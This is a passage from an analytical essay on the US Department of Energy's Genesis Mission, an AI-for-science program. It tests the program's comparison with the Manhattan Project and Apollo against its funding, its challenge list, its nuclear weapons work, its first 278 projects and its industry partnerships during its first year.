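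The essay quotes Alondra Nelson, who was acting director of the White House science office under President Biden. She said that the administration presents itself as deregulatory, but that no government had "leaned in so much into a particular industry" for a very long time, "probably since the early 20th century". She was discussing the administration's AI policy as a whole, including its AI Action Plan, rather than Genesis in particular.

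The remark goes too far if taken literally, because both the bomb project and Apollo came after the early 20th century and the government relied very heavily on industry for both. Nelson (2026) later made a narrower claim in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, a *Science* article, calling the policy one of the most interventionist approaches to technology "in a generation". At a panel that month, transcribed in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), she said the administration had weakened the agencies that police fraud, monopoly and discrimination while steering AI with tools that people don't usually call regulation, such as trade policy and shares in companies like Intel.

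Good evidence supports this narrower claim. Between July and December 2025 the government took stakes of 9.9% in Intel, 15% in the rare earth producer MP Materials and about 10% in two other mining companies, according to *The Genesis Mission and Quantum Technologies* (Narang and Levine, 2025). Genesis involves no such stakes and is a small part of the pattern Nelson describes.

Kennedy Maize reached a similar conclusion from the free-market right in *Trump's AI "Manhattan Project"?* (2025), published on an energy blog. He argued that the mission fits the standard definition of industrial policy and recalled the failure of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. He also quoted Carl Coe, DOE's chief of staff, explaining to a Tennessee business group why the government was entering private markets: "you just don't do it. But this is a national emergency." Maize called the emergency "entirely concocted".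 Coe's remark followed plans for government-owned nuclear power plants, so it isn't direct evidence about Genesis, but it shows a senior DOE official using an emergency to justify something he would normally oppose.

Industrial policy is not necessarily bad. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both directed enormous amounts of public money to chosen companies, but in each case the government was buying a specific thing for its own use. It is harder to know what the public gets in return from Genesis until DOE publishes the terms.

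### Where the money and people would come from

Big Think, a popular science magazine, published an essay asking whether Genesis was a new moonshot or the end of American leadership in fundamental science. The essayist would accept a program in which DOE kept its existing research intact and added new money to link the laboratories' computers and data, but feared that DOE might instead take the money from physics, chemistry and other work that made the laboratories valuable. The launch documents did not specify which DOE would do.

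The essay's arithmetic is wrong because the essayist treats a figure in Gil's letter, more than $2 trillion, as the price of Genesis. Gil was describing what companies across the industry planned to spend on American data centers. The essayist uses the figure to calculate that DOE's whole budget over five years would cover only about 12% of the mission's price. The accusation of "grift" and the claim that the mission would cost over ten times as much as all government-funded science are both based partly on this mistake.

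The rest of the essayist's case doesn't depend on the $2 trillion figure. The administration wanted to cut DOE's budget by about 10% in 2026. Shortly before the October 2025 government shutdown, it dissolved the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel, which had guided particle physics at the laboratories since 1967. An unnamed scientist likened the field to Wile E. Coyote, past the edge of the cliff but "still running". These are good reasons to ask where the Genesis money will come from. The essayist's warning that AI models invent false answers is weaker here, because the laboratories can test what a model predicts.

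Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges, who wrote the CSIS analysis, made the same point about money more carefully. Because the order relies on existing resources, some research programs will lose funds to the Platform, some laboratories will face disruption, and some scientists will lose computing time. Researchers' support for Genesis may depend on who bears these losses.

They also see obstacles in staffing and data. People who can build scientific AI models are scarce and expensive, and DOE has to compete for them while offering government salaries, following hiring restrictions and relying on a workforce already strained by cuts and departures. Combining data may be just as difficult, because DOE's laboratories run on different networks, universities store much of the data that their researchers produce at DOE facilities, and many big experiments have foreign partners. It takes legal agreements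 and trust, which a presidential order can't create.

Girishankar and Borges are otherwise fairly hopeful. They expect AI to speed up discovery at the laboratories and think the harder test is whether Genesis can get agencies, universities, companies and regions to work together. They would judge it by whether:

- scientists close to the research help to set its goals
- its partnerships combine public, private and philanthropic money
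- it protects sensitive work without closing off science
- somebody measures the results
- DOE can change course when a model or project fails

Groves would have had little use for a list like this, because he could give orders and had one customer to satisfy. Girishankar and Borges look instead to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, which proposed federal support for research spread across many institutions. They think Bush had two advantages that Genesis lacks: wartime urgency and the chance to build new institutions instead of reforming old ones. Even so, Congress did not create the National Science Foundation, which grew out of his proposal, until 1950. That five-year delay is a warning for Genesis, whose first working demonstration was due in 270 days.

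### The case for the comparison

Prineha Narang, a quantum scientist at UCLA, and Joshua Levine, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, fully embraced the comparison. They argue that the bomb and the Moon landing succeeded because America treated them as industrial mobilizations rather than science experiments. They want the same for quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small things to build new computers and sensors. American scientists invented the transistor, but Asia came to dominate chip manufacturing. Narang and Levine want Genesis to be the "starting gun" for an effort to keep the same from happening with quantum technology.

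Their history is sound, since most of the Manhattan Project's money went to industrial plants. But it supports a program of factories, supply chains and trained workers, while the order is mainly about computers, data and laboratories. They also disclose that Narang has an interest as an operating partner at an investment firm that backs quantum companies.

Narang and Levine offer a more recent precedent that may be more useful than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Program. In the early 2010s, DOE set out to deploy an exascale supercomputer by 2023, with a numerical target of a billion billion calculations per second. They report that the project finished early and under budget. The same laboratories did the work and companies built the machines, which is roughly how Genesis is supposed to operate.

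Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, defended a version of the comparison close to the order's own. He told GovCIO Media & Research that Genesis was as urgent as the Manhattan Project because global competition was intensifying and AI was advancing fast. Thom Mason, who directs Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Oppenheimer once led, gave more practical reasons for his support. In a statement from the laboratory, he cited its workforce, computing capabilities and "unique data". Both men work for laboratories that stand to gain from the program, but they also know better than most outsiders what those laboratories can do.

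### Accuracy and the race with China

Much of this argument mixes the question of whether Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project with the question of whether AI should be seen as a race with a rival. Li rejects the comparison but accepts that there is a race, which Li expects to be a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. Narang and Levine accept both the comparison and the race, while the CAFE essayist doubts both. Evidence from budgets, contracts and results can settle most of the first question, but the answer to the other depends on how harmful it would be to lose the race.

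In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, challenges a belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, and that the only rational policy is therefore to go as fast as possible and deny China chips. He accepts that the competition is real but thinks a strategy based on this belief could do more harm than the threat itself.

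AI companies helped spread the story, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Yet less than two months later he co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which warned that a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke China.

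The CSIS analysis of Chinese science gives the story some support, and the companies' interest in it doesn't make it false. But the bomb project was urgent because of what Germany might do if it got a bomb first, and coming second in most of Genesis's subjects carries no comparable penalty. If Chinese scientists discover a better battery material and publish it, American researchers can read the paper, although Chinese factories may reach the market sooner. Nuclear weapons research is much closer to the wartime case, because a rival can keep an advance secret and use it as a threat.

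## The comparison against the program's first year, 2026

In November 2025, anyone comparing Genesis to the Manhattan Project had little evidence besides speeches and the order. Over the next year DOE made awards, asked Congress for money and signed up dozens of companies, so there is now a record to check the comparison against.

### How much of the money is new

| Sum | Announced | Purpose | Status |
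|---|---|---|---|
| $320 million | December 2025 | First awards, mainly for the Platform | Partly new, mostly from existing DOE budgets |
| $293 million | March 2026 | Research on the national challenges | Mostly redirected from existing DOE budgets |
| $1.2 billion | Spring 2026 | A DOE Office of AI and Quantum | Requested; both chambers of Congress refused |
| More than $5 billion | July 22, 2026 | Contributions from more than 15 agencies | Commitments from the agencies' own budgets |

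The first awards included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and data for researchers, and $30 million for a consortium building scientific AI models. In its announcement, published by insideHPC as *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), DOE attributed the money to the July 2025 tax and spending law and other DOE appropriations. Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) that some of the awards came from competitions DOE opened in 2024, before the mission existed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, traced most of the $320 million and most of the challenge money to DOE's regular yearly budget. Some of the rest came from the tax law, which gave DOE's nuclear weapons agency $115 million in addition to the $150 million for civilian research.

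The $293 million caused the most resentment among scientists. In April, the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reported that about 10% of existing research budgets in DOE's Office of Science, the largest federal sponsor of basic physical science, would go to Genesis. Many researchers' grants were close to expiring, and the cost of running large facilities was already reducing the money for new grants. The 10% figure is plausible. According to AAU, an association of research universities, the White House's 2027 budget request would cut the office's major research programs by $890 million, or 34%, which implies a current budget of about $2.6 billion. A tenth of that is about $260 million, close to the size of the Genesis call.

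In an interview with Zhang for the first anniversary, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. The money still pays for research, universities lead most of the chosen projects, and DOE officials had said funds might return through future awards. But scientists who have no use for AI in their work have lost a chance at that money, so the complaint is fair even if total research spending stays the same.

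The administration wanted to take the $1.2 billion from hydrogen projects that Congress had funded in the 2021 infrastructure law, as Zhang reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). The money would have supported three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, along with work on quantum computing. The same budget request would have cut the Office of Science's budget by $1.11 billion, nearly as much as the new office would have received, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

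The much larger figure of $5 billion is a set of commitments, which agencies can meet from money they already have. Kratsios told the House science committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, as Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists datasets and research facilities as well as research awards among the agencies' contributions, but doesn't break down the total by agency or year.

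Kratsios also told the committee that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The administration had asked for $4.0 billion for NSF, down from about $8.8 billion. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Liu (2026) reports that Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden White House, welcomed the money for the challenges but worried about the NSF cut. NSF has paid for decades of the basic research behind modern AI, and he did not think Genesis could substitute for it.

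Congress might not accept cuts that large. House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF and a 17% cut to NASA's science programs, while Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for both (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). The Senate draft capped Genesis funding at about $467.8 million across three DOE offices (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). Congress had not passed a 2027 appropriation by the anniversary, so DOE was working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

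"We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. He said he had "no bigger priority" in his life than Congress and had been making the case there for many months. He called Genesis a decade-long effort that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. Groves never had to lobby like this, because congressional leaders had agreed to fund the Manhattan Project without a debate.

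### The program as a share of the economy

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. If the American economy now produces about $31 trillion a year, the same share would be roughly $124 billion. The $5 billion in commitments is about 4% of that, even if the agencies spent it all in one year. The $1.2 billion that Congress refused is 1% of the $124 billion, and the first two rounds of DOE money together are 0.5%. DOE's entire 2025 budget, including its nuclear weapons work, would cover about two-fifths of the $124 billion.

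This is a demanding test because the economy has grown so much since the 1940s. Adjusted only for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost an average of about $6 billion a year. Spending $5 billion in one year would come fairly close, but the White House has not promised to spend the money that quickly, and much of it would have gone to research anyway.

Kratsios said Genesis was the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo. If "resources" means money for the program, DOE's own history contradicts the claim. Federal energy research in the second half of the 1970s cost about $10 billion a year in today's money, roughly twice the whole July commitment.

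The claim is easier to defend if it counts everything the government could direct toward the mission's goals. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* reports that the office supports more than 22,000 researchers at over 300 institutions and all 17 national laboratories. The total is very large once the supercomputers, the weapons laboratories and the other agencies' data are included. Sokhansanj, the legal scholar, described Genesis to Scientific American as a way to focus resources that would otherwise stay scattered across the government.

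Marshaling existing laboratories is a form of mobilization, but it's a weak basis for a comparison with Apollo. An existing laboratory has been marshaled only if its work changes, and most of DOE's research budget still pays for other work. Sixteen DOE laboratories took part in the projects chosen in July. That is broad participation, but it doesn't show how much of each laboratory's effort moved to Genesis.

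### Too many goals

DOE published 26 challenges in February 2026, most of them drawn from projects already under way at its laboratories. They range from fusion energy and water forecasting to cheaper housing and scanning old nuclear records. IFP contrasted them with the Manhattan Project's single goal and argued that so many different aims make it hard for DOE to explain what the program will achieve. When DOE invited applications in March, it listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

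IFP also thinks DOE is attempting two different jobs. A program to clean up nuclear waste faster needs particular datasets and facilities, while a general platform for scientists needs common tools across all the laboratories. IFP wants DOE to decide which has priority and set numerical targets for a handful of outcomes. One challenge already has such targets, which are to halve the delivery time for nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than 50%. IFP wants Congress to provide more money in return for clear priorities and targets.

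At the Genesis Mission summit on July 22, Gil instead announced that the list would grow to 33 challenges, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). IFP acknowledges a political reason for a long list. A shorter one would benefit some laboratories more than others, and members of Congress might oppose a program that did nothing for their districts. More challenges also give agencies such as NASA and the health department a reason to join. But a broad program can end up pursuing conflicting goals, as DOE's energy programs did in the 1970s.

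The overall target of doubling scientific productivity within a decade doesn't solve the problem. At the December 2025 hearing, Gil offered Congress several measures of success: AI computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists adopt them. These are sensible measures, but DOE could improve all of them without getting more discoveries from each dollar or researcher.

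### Nuclear weapons among the challenges

Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes one of the seven original challenges on nuclear weapons and national security, which is to build an automated assistant for weapons experiments. At a Los Alamos facility, giant X-ray machines film mock materials as they implode, which helps scientists understand warheads without exploding one. The assistant would help schedule such experiments, steer them as they run and analyze the results live. Another challenge is to speed up the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers.

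Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar, is fairly relaxed about this. He told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers", which weapons scientists have long relied on, and that nobody is proposing to let AI launch an attack. He places the Genesis plans somewhere between correcting the grammar of a policy memo and handling the launch codes. He does worry that people may treat AI as an oracle when judging whether an attack has happened.

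Sokhansanj thinks the count of seven understates the program's security side. Research on particle accelerators or advanced factories can have military uses, and faster biological research could reveal ways to make weapons. He wants DOE to spend some of the Genesis money on countermeasures and cybersecurity to protect its discoveries.

These challenges are the part of Genesis closest in subject to the Manhattan Project. The administration still included such work in the July list, which had a plan to speed up the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapon components. But this work maintains and modernizes an arsenal that the United States has had for 80 years, whereas Los Alamos in 1943 was trying to build a weapon that no country had.

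### The first projects

In July, DOE chose 278 projects from what it called the largest response to a funding opportunity in its history. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The projects involve 342 institutions, including 157 companies.

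Most of the awards are small. DOE advertised Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The largest project, Prometheus, is a $60 million effort over three years. Idaho National Laboratory leads it and hopes to halve reactor development times and operating costs by using AI in every stage from design to operation.

In October, DOE announced 12 more Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I projects, which brought its count to 297. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the larger awards. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of its fusion demonstration device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models.

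Even if every smaller project gets only the advertised minimum, the whole portfolio will cost about $360 million, more than the $293 million DOE first offered. DOE will therefore probably need money from later years' budgets to finish the projects. It warned in July that choosing a project for negotiations did not commit it to funding that project.

A portfolio like this has advantages for research. If a few dozen projects fail, the others can continue. University scientists can also test ideas that no central planner would have picked. The Manhattan Project tried several methods at once too, but all of them were meant to produce an atomic bomb. In the Genesis Mission, a better fusion simulation doesn't improve the RNA database, although both teams may use the same computers.

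### What the companies give and get

According to IFP, DOE has memorandums of understanding, which are normally statements of intent, with at least 24 partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Many companies also take part through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 organizations in July to around 70 in November. IFP says members provide computing power, expertise, other in-kind help, or tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. In return, members get access to DOE's data, experts and facilities.

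Wilkinson reported that industry partners have committed a combined $2.5 billion, including computing, access to models and tokens. That is about half as much as the federal commitments and far more than DOE's own Genesis awards. The contributions may cost the companies less than $2.5 billion, since spare computing time is cheaper to give away than cash. The companies could also gain experimental data and expert feedback, which are hard to buy and can help them improve their models.

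The companies own the leading general-purpose models. Scientists who win Genesis awards can use "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", along with DOE's supercomputers. DOE is also paying for specialized scientific models, and IFP suggests making such models openly available. If the partnerships ended, the laboratories would keep their data, instruments and supercomputers but could lose access to the strongest AI systems.

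DOE can't change this position by spending more. IFP puts industry's investment in new AI data centers at over $100 billion, and doubts that the government should try to lead in computing on its own. By Gil's figure, private companies plan to invest more than $2 trillion in American computing and data centers over five years, or at least $400 billion a year. That would be about 1.3% of today's GDP, three times the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. The United States does have an AI effort on the scale of those programs, but private companies pay for it and decide what to build.

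Genesis is therefore far from state-led AI development. The government chooses the scientific problems, pays for much of the research and runs the laboratories that test the results, but it does not own the most capable models or direct the companies that train them. In April, Gil complained about the government's shortage of AI supercomputing. The supercomputers in the $1.2 billion request would have given DOE somewhat more independence, but Congress turned the request down.

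The government and the companies depend on each other more than Zhang Zhipeng's image of the government as a tenant suggests, though the balance could shift. If the companies' models became good enough at science that they no longer needed much federal data, DOE would have less to bargain with. If progress came to depend mainly on real experiments, DOE's laboratories would become more valuable.

### Officials' language a year later

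Officials relied less on the Manhattan Project comparison in their main written announcements of 2026. On July 22, Kratsios credited America's greatest scientific achievements to "national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions" and called Genesis the next chapter in that tradition. He was plainly alluding to the earlier programs, but neither the White House announcement nor DOE's announcement of the projects that day named them. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* still mentioned that officials had compared Genesis to both programs.

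Gil preferred to talk about scientific instruments. In June he told Nuwer (2026), in *Darío Gil*, that AI and quantum computers would transform science as telescopes and microscopes had. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* calls the system "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". By November he was describing an "Internet of Science". These comparisons suit a shared research platform better than a comparison to a bomb does, because scientists can use an instrument for many purposes and it never has to be finished. But press releases are only a small part of what officials say, so the change in wording may not reflect a decision to drop the older comparison.

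The vocabulary changed again in the autumn, after an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". DOE's October announcement used the term throughout, and Gil spoke of "the promise of Super Intelligence for science" in a statement that did not mention the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The name could easily mislead readers who know Aschenbrenner's use of it for AI much smarter than humans, because DOE's announcement applies it to software that helps design microchips and run particle accelerators.

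Wright's first yearly report was due on November 24, 2026. The order doesn't require anyone to publish it, so he could meet the deadline without Congress or the public seeing it. For the anniversary, DOE published a fact sheet and Gil gave interviews.
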